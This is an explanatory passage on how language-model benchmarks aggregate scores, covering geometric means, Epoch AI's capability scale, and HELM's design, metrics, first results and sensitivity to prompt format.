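The geometric mean suits measures that are already ratios of errors. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, uses it to average each model's errors relative to a simple baseline forecast, so halving the error on one task offsets doubling it on another. The benchmark limits the ratios to between 0.01 and 100 to contain extreme values, and the choice of baseline does not affect the ranking as long as no ratio hits these limits.

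Zeros are a bigger problem for a suite like CUGE. A model that solved nothing in Math23k would have a geometric mean of zero, however well it did on the other six datasets. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how economically organisations use AI models, avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. But the result depends on the number chosen. With seven datasets, replacing a zero with 0.1% instead of 1% lowers the geometric mean by 28%.

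A severe penalty for one weak result is sometimes intended. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-made videos, rates quality on three aspects and gives two example sets of ratings, (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0.75, 0.05). Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335. A video that fails badly on one aspect is arguably a bad video, but it is less clear that a chatbot's overall score should fall sharply because it can't match classical poems.

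The idea reached language benchmarks around the time of CUGE. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) proposed the geometric mean because a plain average implicitly gives more weight to tasks with more room for improvement. Shavrina and Malykh then recalculated several leaderboards with geometric and harmonic means in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021). Humans rose from third place to first on SuperGLUE, ahead of DeBERTa, and from sixteenth to first on GLUE. The rankings on two multilingual benchmarks, XTREME and XGLUE, stayed the same.

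The change in the SuperGLUE ranking came from the choice of datasets rather than the type of mean. Shavrina and Malykh's new averages include SuperGLUE's two diagnostic datasets, which the official score leaves out and on which humans do better than DeBERTa. With those two included, humans also rank first on the arithmetic mean, by 89.4 to 88.3. Without them, DeBERTa stays ahead even on the geometric mean, by 89.9 to 89.1. The GLUE result may have the same cause, since the 11 tasks they count also seem to include a diagnostic set.

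In other cases, too, the type of mean makes little difference to the order. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) ranked language models by energy use with both a plain sum and a geometric mean, and the rankings correlated at 0.985 or higher. But the geometric mean stopped tests with long outputs from dominating the total.

### Alternatives to dividing by one baseline

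An index can use two reference models instead of one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that maps a lower reference score f to 0 and an upper reference score h to 1, so a model's score s becomes (s − f)/(h − f). Unlike a single baseline, this accounts for how far apart models are on each test. Totals are comparable only if they use the same references.

It can also exaggerate small differences. If mT5-Small and mT5-XXL were the references for CUGE's lite version, CPM-2 would score 1.65 on summarisation and 1.18 on mathematics. Its lead of 1.1 ROUGE points over mT5-XXL would count more than three times as much as its lead of 7.8 points on Math23k, because the two references are only 1.7 ROUGE points apart.

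The research group Epoch AI estimates the scale from the results of many models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, which resembles the statistics of school testing, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The same gain in accuracy can therefore reflect different gains in capability on different tests.

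Epoch AI also uses two reference models, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but they only set the units after the calculation, so choosing others would not change the ranking. However, the method needs a lot of data, and Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The method also gives each model a single capability score. Producing a profile like CUGE's would require a separate fit for each of the seven capabilities, and CUGE has only one dataset each for mathematics and conversation.

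## HELM, 2022: every use case measured on several metrics

HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, measures a model on the same dataset in up to seven ways and keeps the results separate, whereas CUGE combines its results into one score per dataset and then into an index. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released HELM in November 2022. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes the outcome as a matrix of scores, with use cases as rows and metrics as columns.

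The HELM team wanted to cover many uses of language models, state which ones it had left out, measure more than accuracy, and test every model under the same conditions. Before HELM, the average model had published results for only 17.9% of HELM's main scenarios, and the papers that introduced Google's T5 and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model had no datasets in common. The team ran 30 models itself, which raised the average to 96.0%. According to *Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee, 2022), the post that announced HELM, the purpose was to show both the capabilities and the risks of these models.

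### The taxonomy and the selection

HELM has two levels: a taxonomy of the scenarios and metrics that a tester might want and, below it, the set of tests that Liang and colleagues built. Comparing the two shows which scenarios and metrics the tests don't cover.

A scenario is a use case with three parts: a task, a domain and a language. The domain covers the kind of text, the people who wrote it or appear in it, and its period. The paper's examples include answering questions about doctors' present-day clinical notes in English and detecting toxic content in Egyptian tweets in Arabic. Both fit the taxonomy, although HELM had no test for either in 2022.

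Liang and colleagues started from research conferences, unlike Yao and colleagues, who had started from a school syllabus. For tasks, they listed the usual ones for each track of ACL 2022, a major conference on language processing. For metrics, they went through the topics of AI conferences and collected 32 properties that researchers want from a system, from accuracy to emotional intelligence.

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" then sorts the properties by what a tester would need to measure them. Interpretability, for example, requires access to the inside of the model. A tester can measure seven properties just by sending text to the model and reading its output: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and inference efficiency (the resources needed to produce an answer). These became HELM's metric categories, and efficiency also covers the resources used in training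 for models whose developers published enough details. The categories were chosen more for feasibility than for importance. Privacy and security are absent because a tester would need to know more about the model or the product around it.

In choosing tasks for HELM, the team dropped those that did not suit English text models, such as translation and image captioning, and kept those it considered user-facing. This left question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection. The team added a mixed category for other kinds of text classification. It excluded named entity recognition, which CUGE includes, because that task is usually a step inside a larger program.

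Raji and colleagues had criticised GLUE because its tasks reflected what researchers found interesting. A taxonomy based on a conference programme has some of the same bias, as Liang and colleagues accept. They point out that a long research tradition does not make a task important to society, and that start-ups were already selling language models for uses the field had hardly studied, such as writing advertising copy.

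HELM covers tasks, domains and varieties of English separately because testing every combination of task and domain would have been too expensive. This can miss important combinations, such as detecting toxicity in texts by members of marginalised groups.

### One exam question from scenario to score

MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. One anatomy question asks which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis, and the dataset marks homeostasis as correct. The scenario is a list of such items, split into a training part and a test part. Each item has an input and reference answers.

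The next step is adaptation, in which HELM uses a prompt to make a general text generator answer anatomy questions. The prompt starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about anatomy. Five solved questions from the training part follow, each ending with the letter of the right answer. The test question comes last, with its options labelled A to D and the word "Answer:" at the end. HELM lets the model continue the text by a single token, a short unit of text. The temperature is set to zero, so the model always returns its most probable token. If that token is "D", the answer is correct.

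HELM tests models by prompting them, which leaves them unchanged, unlike the fine-tuning that produced CUGE's first results. Every model gets the same prompt. The five solved examples in the prompt stay the same for all test questions, because a real user might have only a handful. The choice of examples can affect the score, so the team ran each test three times with different ones.

Another way to test a model on multiple-choice questions is to attach each option to the question separately and check which option the model assigns the highest probability. HELM uses this method for HellaSwag, a dataset whose options are possible continuations of a scene. HELM's first results showed that the choice between the two methods can change a model's accuracy drastically.

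The model returns an answer and a probability, and the metrics use both. Accuracy on a single question is either 1 or 0. In the paper's illustrative results for all the anatomy questions, accuracy is 57.1% and calibration error is 22.1 points. Accuracy falls to 55.1% when the wording is changed to test robustness, and to 52.4% when it is changed to test fairness.

### The 16 core scenarios

Liang and colleagues call 16 scenarios "core", which means only that they measured a range of metrics on them.

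| Task | Scenario | What the model has to do | Accuracy metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | NaturalQuestions, open-book | Answer a Google query from a Wikipedia passage | F1 |
| | NaturalQuestions, closed-book | Answer the same kind of query without a passage | F1 |
| | NarrativeQA | Answer questions on the plot of a book or film | F1 |
| | QuAC | Answer the next question in a conversation about an article | F1 |
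| | BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions | Exact match |
| | HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation of a scene | Exact match |
| | OpenBookQA | Answer elementary science questions | Exact match |
| | TruthfulQA | Answer questions that invite common misconceptions | Exact match |
| | MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects | Exact match |
| Information retrieval | MS MARCO, regular | Rank web passages for a Bing query | RR@10 |
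| | MS MARCO, TREC | Do the same for fewer queries with finer relevance labels | NDCG@10 |
| Summarisation | CNN/DailyMail | Summarise a news article in a few sentences | ROUGE-2 |
| | XSUM | Summarise a BBC article in one sentence | ROUGE-2 |
| Sentiment analysis | IMDB | Decide whether a film review is positive | Exact match |
| Toxicity detection | CivilComments | Decide whether a reader's comment is toxic | Exact match |
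| Other classification | RAFT | Sort texts in 11 practical tasks | Exact match |

"Accuracy" in HELM covers all the metrics in the last column. RR@10 depends on the position of the first relevant passage, so third place scores 1/3, and anything below tenth place scores 0. NDCG@10 also accounts for how relevant each passage is. HELM prompts the model separately on whether each passage answers the query, then ranks the passages by the probability of "yes".

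Nine of the 16 scenarios test question answering, while two test summarisation, both using news articles. The boundaries between scenarios are partly accidental. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), a study of HELM's costs and reliability, notes that groupings can have historical reasons and gives RAFT as an example. RAFT's 11 tasks range from spotting side effects of drugs to sorting bank customers' queries, but they count as one scenario because an earlier benchmark had bundled them. NaturalQuestions counts as two because HELM uses it both with the passage and without it (closed-book). As with CUGE's hierarchy, these groupings affect averages of the results. In an average over scenarios, each RAFT task would have an eleventh of the weight of closed-book NaturalQuestions.

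### Calibration, robustness and fairness

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate. If it labels 1,000 sentences toxic with a probability of 0.7 each, about 700 should be toxic. This matters to anyone who wants to pass doubtful cases to a human. HELM reports the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers by the model's confidence, divides them into ten equal groups, or bins, and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

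ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) × |confidenceᵢ − accuracyᵢ|

Here n is the number of answers, nᵢ the number in bin i, and the other two terms are averages for that bin. An invented case with ten answers and two bins shows the calculation:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident half | 5 | 50% | 3 (60%) | 10 points |
| More confident half | 5 | 90% | 3 (60%) | 30 points |

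The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 0.20. The vertical bars in the formula make every gap positive. Without them, the model's underconfidence in one bin would offset its overconfidence in the other, and the result would be 0.10. The version for finite data in the paper's appendix omits the bars, although the general definition just before it has them.

A model can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, a model that guesses among four options and assigns each answer a probability of 25% is perfectly calibrated. HELM therefore also reports accuracy on the 10% of answers in which the model is most confident, which shows whether the model can tell easy questions from hard ones.

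For robustness, HELM repeats each question in an altered form. It puts the text in lower case, contracts phrases such as "it is", tries to misspell each word with a probability of 10%, and replaces each space with one to three spaces. A person would still understand the question. The model gets credit for an item only if it answers both the original and the altered version correctly:

robustness = (1/n) × Σᵢ minⱼ m(i, j)

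In this formula, m(i, j) is the model's score on version j of item i, and the original counts as one of the versions. Robustness can therefore never exceed accuracy. A model that gets 57 of 100 questions right, and 55 of those right again with typos, has a robustness of 55%. Robustness does not rise if typos turn a wrong answer into a right one.

The worst-case rule also penalises instability of any kind, so the gap between accuracy and robustness doesn't measure only sensitivity to spelling. A model that guessed afresh each time among four options would score 25% on accuracy but only about 6% on robustness, even though typos made no difference to it.

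For BoolQ and IMDB, HELM also tests whether a model responds to changes that matter, which small changes that keep the meaning cannot test. It uses contrast sets, in which earlier researchers had edited the texts so that the correct answer changed. For instance, a film review might turn from negative to positive, and the model should change its answer too.

HELM also applies the worst-case rule to measure fairness, but with different alterations. It replaces Standard American English words with African American English equivalents, swaps names associated with different races or genders, and swaps terms such as "grandfather" and "grandmother". If the correct answer contains one of these words, HELM changes it as well. When a dataset records who wrote a text or whom it is about, HELM also compares accuracy between groups. CivilComments, for example, marks comments that mention Muslims, women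 or Black people.

### Bias, toxicity and efficiency

Fairness in HELM concerns how accurately a model performs a task for different groups. Bias concerns the text that the model writes, whether or not it answers the question. HELM counts words such as "he", "father", "she" and "mother" in the outputs and compares their shares with an even split. In the paper's example, the outputs contain five male words and two female ones:

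½ × (|5/7 − ½| + |2/7 − ½|) = 0.214

A score of zero means the groups are mentioned equally often, and the maximum for two groups is 0.5. To measure stereotypes, HELM makes the same calculation on only the outputs that mention a given profession, such as "mathematician", then averages the results over a long list of professions. For race, it counts surnames that it assigns to White, Hispanic or Asian people. It has no surname list for Black people, so the race score cannot show whether a model leaves them out.

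For toxicity, HELM sends each output to Perspective API, an automated classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. The score is the share of outputs with a probability of at least 50%. The paper gives an example in which one of three completions counts as toxic, so the score is 1/3. The one counted as toxic is "son of an immigrant grocer", in a sentence about the father of the American politician Caspar Weinberger, which is a clear misclassification if the classifier really produced this result.

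HELM measures efficiency in both training and use. It estimates training energy by multiplying the number of processors by their average power, the hours of training and a factor of 1.1 for overheads such as cooling. Meta's OPT-175B ran on 992 processors at about 0.4 kilowatts each for 33 days, which used 346 megawatt-hours. Multiplying this by the carbon intensity of the local electricity gives about 127 tonnes of CO₂. BLOOM, a model of similar size from the BigScience project, used more energy, 474 megawatt-hours, but caused only about 30 tonnes because its developers trained it in France, where electricity has a lower carbon intensity. These rough estimates leave out the manufacture of the chips.

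Response times are hard to compare because companies run their models on different equipment, so HELM gives two figures. The denoised runtime estimates how long a request takes on the provider's own system without random delays such as queues. The idealised runtime estimates how long the request would take if every model ran on the same hardware and software, but HELM can estimate this only for models whose architecture is public.

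### The empty cells in the grid

With 16 scenarios and seven metric categories, the grid has 112 cells. Liang and colleagues measured 98, or 87.5%.

| Scenarios | Accuracy | Calibration | Robustness | Fairness | Bias | Toxicity | Efficiency | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 20 of 28 |
| CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 of 14 |
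| The other ten | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 70 of 70 |

In the four multiple-choice scenarios, the model writes no text that could be biased or toxic. HELM's calibration formula does not apply to summaries, because a summary is not simply right or wrong. HELM also omits robustness and fairness for summaries because the team doubted that the measurements would be valid, since it is unclear how the reference summary should change when names or spellings in the article are altered.

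The figure of 98 somewhat overstates the coverage. In BoolQ, IMDB, CivilComments, RAFT and the two MS MARCO scenarios, the expected output is a label such as "yes" or "positive". Unless a model ignores the format, such outputs hardly ever contain male or female words or insults. HELM still counts bias and toxicity as measured in these scenarios, which accounts for 12 filled cells. Only six other scenarios produce outputs that could show something about bias or toxicity, and four of these ask for short answers.

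### Targeted scenarios for skills and risks

The core scenarios show how a model performs in use, but not why it fails. A wrong answer about a film plot may result from poor reading, missing knowledge or bad reasoning. Liang and colleagues therefore added 26 targeted scenarios, which cover three skills and four risks and bring the total to 42.

| Target | Examples of tests |
|---|---|
| Language | Predict ordinary text; prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one |
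| Knowledge | Complete a statement of fact |
| Reasoning | Apply rules to abstract symbols; solve problems in mathematics, programming and law |
| Memorisation and copyright | Continue the opening of a book or a piece of Linux source code |
| Disinformation | Write headlines for a false claim; write messages that divide social groups |
| Bias | Answer questions where a stereotype suggests an answer |
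| Toxicity | Continue harmless and provocative sentence openings |

The skill tests are designed to isolate individual skills. BLiMP, a grammar test, pairs "Craig explored that grocery store" with the same sentence ending in "stores", and the model should assign a higher probability to the correct version. WikiFact, which the team built from the Wikidata database, tests knowledge of single facts, such as the capital of France, using simple sentences that require little reading comprehension or reasoning.

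For reasoning, HELM includes tasks that need almost no knowledge or language. In one, the model sees a sequence of opening and closing brackets and has to add the missing closing brackets in the right order. The team assumes that such basic operations are necessary for reasoning about any subject. To avoid relying on this assumption alone, it also included realistic problems, such as LegalSupport, a new dataset in which the model decides which of two court rulings better supports a legal argument.

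The risk tests look for harms that ordinary use may not reveal. To measure memorisation, HELM gives the model the beginning of a copyrighted passage and checks how much of the continuation it reproduces word for word. In one question from BBQ, the bias test, a 72-year-old takes a seat at the back of a concert hall while a grandson asks for one at the front, and the model must answer who was hard of hearing. The correct answer is that there is not enough information. A second version supplies the missing information to test whether the model still gives the stereotyped answer when the evidence contradicts it. Human raters judged the models' disinformation texts because no automatic metric could measure whether a headline was persuasive.

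This gives HELM a partial capability layer similar to CUGE's. Its only named skills are language, knowledge and reasoning, and most core scenarios belong to none of them. The four exceptions are HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU, which count under both question answering and knowledge. Listing a dataset under two headings suits datasets that test several things at once better than CUGE's single placement does, but it also means that HELM's knowledge results are not independent of its core results. The targeted scenarios use metrics chosen for each purpose, so a reader cannot look up, for instance, the calibration or fairness of a model's legal reasoning.

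*VHELM* (2024), the later version for models that accept images, explicitly assigns every test an "aspect", the dimension under evaluation, as well as a scenario, an adaptation and a metric.

### Reasons for one setting and for a list of gaps

Most earlier benchmarks measured only accuracy on their main datasets and used separate datasets for toxicity or bias, if they covered them at all. Liang and colleagues object that this treats the other qualities as secondary. It also hides trade-offs. If one model is more accurate on medical questions and another is better calibrated on film reviews, a hospital cannot tell which to prefer. Measuring both qualities on the same medical questions lets the hospital decide how much accuracy it would give up for more reliable probabilities.

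The argument for measuring several metrics on each use case is strong for calibration and robustness, which HELM measures on nearly all core scenarios, but weaker for toxicity. The team found very little toxic output in the core scenarios, so it added RealToxicityPrompts, the kind of special dataset it had criticised others for relying on. The core scenarios measure toxicity in ordinary use, while RealToxicityPrompts measures it when a model is provoked.

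HELM's list of gaps follows from its taxonomy. The largest gap was language, because the 2022 version tested only English, even for multilingual models such as BLOOM and Tsinghua's GLM. It included African American English and the English of countries such as India, Kenya and Singapore. For the national varieties, however, it measured only how well a model predicts text, which is weak evidence of how well the model would serve users in those countries.

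Liang and colleagues also list clinical, financial and educational texts and customer service as missing domains. This slightly overstates the gaps, since RAFT includes bank customers' queries and texts about drug side effects. They call it an oversight that HELM lacks data-to-text generation, which CUGE includes. They planned to cover dialogue in a separate study. They also list planning as a missing skill, and spam and fraud as missing risks. They could not test some prominent models, such as Google's PaLM, because they had no access.

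The team hoped that others would help extend HELM to fill the gaps it had listed. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) was one later extension beyond English. The software's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, states that the framework entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026.

### Disputed measures and their defence

The bias score is the most questionable of the seven. Counting words is a crude method, and Liang and colleagues concede that nobody has properly validated their bias measures. People mention gender more often when it surprises them, as in "male nurse", so a high count may itself reflect a stereotype. The even split is also a problem, because a faithful summary of an article about a men's football match contains mostly male words and so raises the bias score. The team responds that the formula also works with other reference shares,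 but HELM's published scores use the even split. They are more useful for comparing models on the same articles than for measuring how biased any of them is.

Two collections of sentence pairs had been the usual choice for testing bias, but Blodgett and colleagues showed in 2021 that many of the pairs did not validly measure stereotypes. HELM therefore uses the BBQ dataset for its targeted bias test, though the HELM paper warns that BBQ may share some of these faults.

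Critics also object to Perspective API, and more generally to using software to judge toxicity. Whether a remark is offensive depends on its context and on who is judging, but HELM applies the same classifier and threshold everywhere. Liang and colleagues reply that researchers have studied this classifier thoroughly and know its weaknesses, unlike those of newer and possibly better ones. They also published all model outputs so that others can apply a different classifier. This is a reasonable defence, but knowing about the errors does not remove them from the scores. Toxicity is rare in the core scenarios, so a few false alarms could make up much of the result.

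The fairness changes have a similar weakness. They replace single words, but African American English also has its own grammar. The team agrees, but expects its method to exaggerate differences between groups, and so to be more likely to reveal problems than to hide them. However, a lower score may partly reflect the model's trouble with an unnatural mixture of dialects.

Standard prompts may also be unfair to some models. BigScience designed T0++ to follow instructions without solved examples, and Google did not design T5 for prompts of this kind. Both may do better under other conditions. Liang and colleagues answer that users should not need a special prompt for each model, and suggest that developers state how testers should use their models. HELM's scores therefore apply to a model used with a particular prompt, and a company that fine-tunes a small model for one purpose may get different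 results.

Contamination remained largely unresolved because most developers had not disclosed their training data, so the team could only list known cases. T0++, for example, had trained on data from at least six of the core scenarios, including BoolQ and IMDB. To save money, HELM also used at most 1,000 test items per scenario. With 1,000 items, the margin of error for a model near 50% accuracy is about three percentage points either way. Liang and colleagues warn that some of their comparisons may not be statistically significant.

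The grid also makes models harder to rank. One model is rarely better than another on every metric in every scenario, so anyone who wants an overall winner has to decide which metrics and scenarios matter most. Liang and colleagues think this reflects the real choice users face, since a phone company may care more about speed than a law firm does. They admit that so many numbers can overwhelm readers and that single figures, such as GDP for an economy, are useful despite their flaws. They did not propose an overall score in 2022, but they reported how often each model beat the others on a given metric, and HELM's later rankings by mean win rate were based on this.

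## What HELM's first run of 30 models showed

The HELM team published its first results in November 2022, and newer models have long since overtaken all 30 that it tested. The results are still useful for checking HELM's design, because they show how much other metrics add to accuracy and how far a standard prompt makes comparisons fair.

### The size of the run

The 30 models came from 12 organisations. Liang and colleagues made 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario, totalling 17.4 million queries and about 12.2 billion tokens. Commercial API fees came to $38,001 at list prices, though the companies had given the team credits. The ten open models took about 19,500 GPU hours (hours on one graphics processor), including 4,200 for BLOOM. These figures leave out three closed models, whose developers covered the costs.

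HELM raised average coverage of the core scenarios from 17.9% to 96.0%, and the remaining gaps had technical causes. Five models, including T5 and GLM, did not supply the probabilities that HellaSwag and one of the web-search scenarios require, and errors in AI21's interface prevented a few more tests.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its accuracy comparisons with other models. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA with 530 billion parameters, came second, and Anthropic's model, a tenth of that size, came third. The OpenAI and Anthropic models had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and the HELM team suspected that this explained much of their success. Text-davinci-002 still did badly on some tasks. It scored 40.8% on a RAFT task about choosing papers for a systematic review, while several other models reached 97.5%.

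### Accuracy, robustness and fairness

For each scenario, the team calculated how strongly each pair of metrics correlated across the models. Accuracy, robustness and fairness correlated very strongly in all scenarios.

The scoring rule explains part of this correlation, because a model's robustness and fairness scores cannot exceed its accuracy. Suppose three models have accuracies of 40%, 60% and 80%, and each loses a tenth of its correct answers when typos are added. Their robustness scores are then 36%, 54% and 72%, which correlate perfectly with accuracy and rank the models in the same order. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends partly on how they measured robustness and fairness.

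The extra columns are more useful for finding exceptions. TNLG v2 had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when HELM altered the text. It lost almost 34 points, while models typically lost five to ten on the question-answering scenarios. This matters to anyone choosing a model to answer hastily typed questions, and the strong overall correlation doesn't show it. The size of the drop would be a better headline figure than the robustness score, which mostly repeats accuracy.

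Smaller exceptions are less reliable. On HellaSwag, Cohere's largest model beat TNLG v2 by 1.2 points on accuracy but trailed it by 1.8 on fairness. With at most 1,000 questions, that reversal could easily be due to chance.

The type of alteration matters too. GLM lost only 1.7 points on IMDB's film reviews when HELM added typos and similar noise, but fell from 95.6% to 86.9% on the contrast sets, where small edits reverse the correct answer. GPT-J, a small open model, had 55% accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions but got only 3.6% right on the contrast-set measure. A model that always gave the same answer would produce this pattern, because it would be right about half the time but hardly ever on both versions. Adding typos would not reveal this problem, since typos leave the correct answer unchanged.

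### Calibration, bias and toxicity

A model's accuracy did not reliably predict its calibration. HellaSwag and OpenBookQA both test common sense, but more accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA (correlation above 0.8) and worse calibrated on HellaSwag (correlation above 0.85). The two most accurate models on HellaSwag, text-davinci-002 and Cohere's largest, got about 81% right but had calibration errors of 29 and 34 points. A reader who wanted to use a model's probabilities to flag doubtful answers would therefore need to check its calibration as well as its accuracy.

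However, the figures in that column depend on how the error is calculated. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared two common methods on small open models. One uses the model's raw probability for its chosen answer label, and the other first rescales the probabilities of all valid labels to add up to 100%. Across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the choice of method changed the error by 15 points on average. In the most extreme case, the error was 89 points by the first method and 7 by the second.

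The results on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, give a reason not to treat accuracy as a sign of good behaviour in general. The three most accurate models were text-davinci-002 (89.5%), T0++ (48.4%) and TNLG v2 (44.9%). When a question did not contain enough information to answer it, the bias of these three models matched social stereotypes, while all the others were biased in the opposite direction. But the pattern involves only three models. None of the others scored above 40%, and guessing among BBQ's three answer options gives 33%, so their opposite bias may be weak evidence of what they had learned.

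Toxicity was so rare in the core scenarios that its average correlations with other metrics were close to zero. The bias scores varied more, but the one for racial representation on NarrativeQA hardly distinguished between models, since all but three scored 0.667. This is the highest bias score that HELM's formula allows with three racial groups, and a model gets it whenever all the names counted belong to one group. The models rarely produced names that counted, so a handful could be enough for the highest score.

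A metric may therefore correlate weakly with accuracy either because it captures something that accuracy misses, as calibration does, or because it contains too little signal to correlate with anything. Surprisingly, models with better fairness scores tended to mention men and women less evenly, with an average correlation above 0.5. The team calls this a trade-off, but it may partly reflect the crude word counts behind the bias score.

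### One dataset in two formats

The most awkward finding for HELM's standard conditions concerned multiple-choice questions, where a tester can present the options separately or together. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scene in which someone has just started a toaster, with four possible endings that include taking out the toast and watering the garden. If the options are presented separately, the model calculates how probable each ending is as a continuation of the scene, and the most probable one counts as its answer. If they are presented together, the prompt lists all four endings, as in the MMLU example, and the model has to compare them and link its choice to a letter.

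Meta's OPT-175B scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when the options were presented separately, which put it among the most accurate models. When they were presented together, it scored 30.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It scored 54.8% with a third method, which presents the options separately but corrects for how probable each option is on its own.

The comparison changes both how the options are presented and the number of solved examples, because the separate prompts had none and the joint prompt had five. Results for a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, suggest that the examples did not cause the gap between the two formats, since adding them narrowed it. Lee and colleagues found that five examples raised the model's score with joint options from 25.2% to 56.1% but left its score with separate options almost unchanged (78.5% without them, 78.7% with them).

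The likely reason is that OPT had learned to continue text, which is what the separate format requires. Its 79.1% score is therefore not necessarily its true level of common sense. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) tested models on HellaSwag with the description removed or replaced by filler text, and the results suggest that the description adds little for most questions. A model can often pick the right ending because the wrong ones read badly.

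### The limits of a standard prompt

If every model did better with separate options, HELM could simply use that format. But the best format differs between models, as the results on OpenBookQA show:

| Format | OPT-175B | Anthropic's model | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 44.6 | 44.4 | OPT by 0.2 |
| Separate, corrected | 58.6 | 55.8 | OPT by 2.8 |
| Together | 30.9 | 69.6 | Anthropic by 38.7 |
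| Best format for each model | 58.6 | 69.6 | Anthropic by 11.0 |

In each of the first three rows, both models were tested under the same conditions, yet the results range from a small lead for OPT to a huge one for Anthropic's model. A standard prompt stops developers from choosing the format that favours their own model, but it cannot make the format suit all models equally well. Every score therefore reflects both what a model knows and how well it handles the format.

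Using each model's best format would remove some of this effect, but it would favour developers who try more formats and be less informative for someone who has to use one format for everything. Publishing results for several formats, as the team did for a few models and scenarios, is more honest than using one format for all models or only the best format for each, though it multiplies the number of runs.

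Wording had similar effects. With one prompt, Anthropic's model scored 67.3% on open-book NaturalQuestions, while BLOOM fell from around 60% to 8.5%. The choice of solved examples usually mattered less. For 24 of 28 models, the typical gap between the best and worst of three sets of examples was under three points. On open-book NaturalQuestions, however, OpenAI's davinci scored 37.6%, 61.1% and 63.6% with three different sets.

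### Prompt sensitivity in newer models

The problem is now smaller for the strongest models, at least when they can write out an answer and the scoring method can handle its format. It remains serious for many small open models and for tests that require an exact format.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. Recent frontier models can be much steadier. *CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 counting problems, each in two equivalent wordings. Like HELM's robustness score, its strictest measure requires a correct answer to both. GPT-5.1 scored 82.3% on the original wording but 74.2% on both, while GPT-5.5 lost only 0.8 points, from 92.6% to 91.8%. The problems cover only one narrow kind of mathematics. Still, GPT-5.5 would have lost about five points if its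 mistakes on the two wordings had been unrelated, so its high accuracy alone doesn't explain the small loss.

Some of the models' apparent sensitivity to prompts came from how their answers were scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompts per dataset. They compared conventional scoring, such as checking the probabilities of the answer options, with having a second language model judge whether each written answer was correct. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, switching to the second model's judgments raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

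Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small models to reason before answering, but their scoring program read only the first character of the output. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 14.2%, compared with 79.6% with other prompts. When a different program corrected this scoring error by searching the same outputs for the final answer, accuracy rose to 75.5%.

Better scoring reduces the effect of prompts but does not remove it. On GPQA Diamond, which contains very hard science questions, the correlation between Hua and colleagues' rankings of the four open models reached only 0.50 with the improved method. Human raters also checked a sample of answers from Google's Gemma-2. The model was either right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12 on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Prompts seem to matter most when a model is unsure.

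The choice between separate and joint options also still matters. With no solved examples, the 22 open models that Lee and colleagues tested averaged 70.8% on HellaSwag with separate options and 34.4% with joint ones. On ARC-Challenge the order was reversed, at 41.5% and 77.8%. For some newer models, solved examples have turned HellaSwag's original pattern around:

| Model | Separate options, no examples | Joint options, five examples |
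|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022) | 79.1 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.3 | 88.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 80.7 | 93.6 |

The OPT figure comes from a different test set-up, so small differences mean little. But the first column shows almost no progress since 2022, while the second shows gains of up to 63 points. A benchmark that only tested each answer option separately would not have shown most of the improvement.

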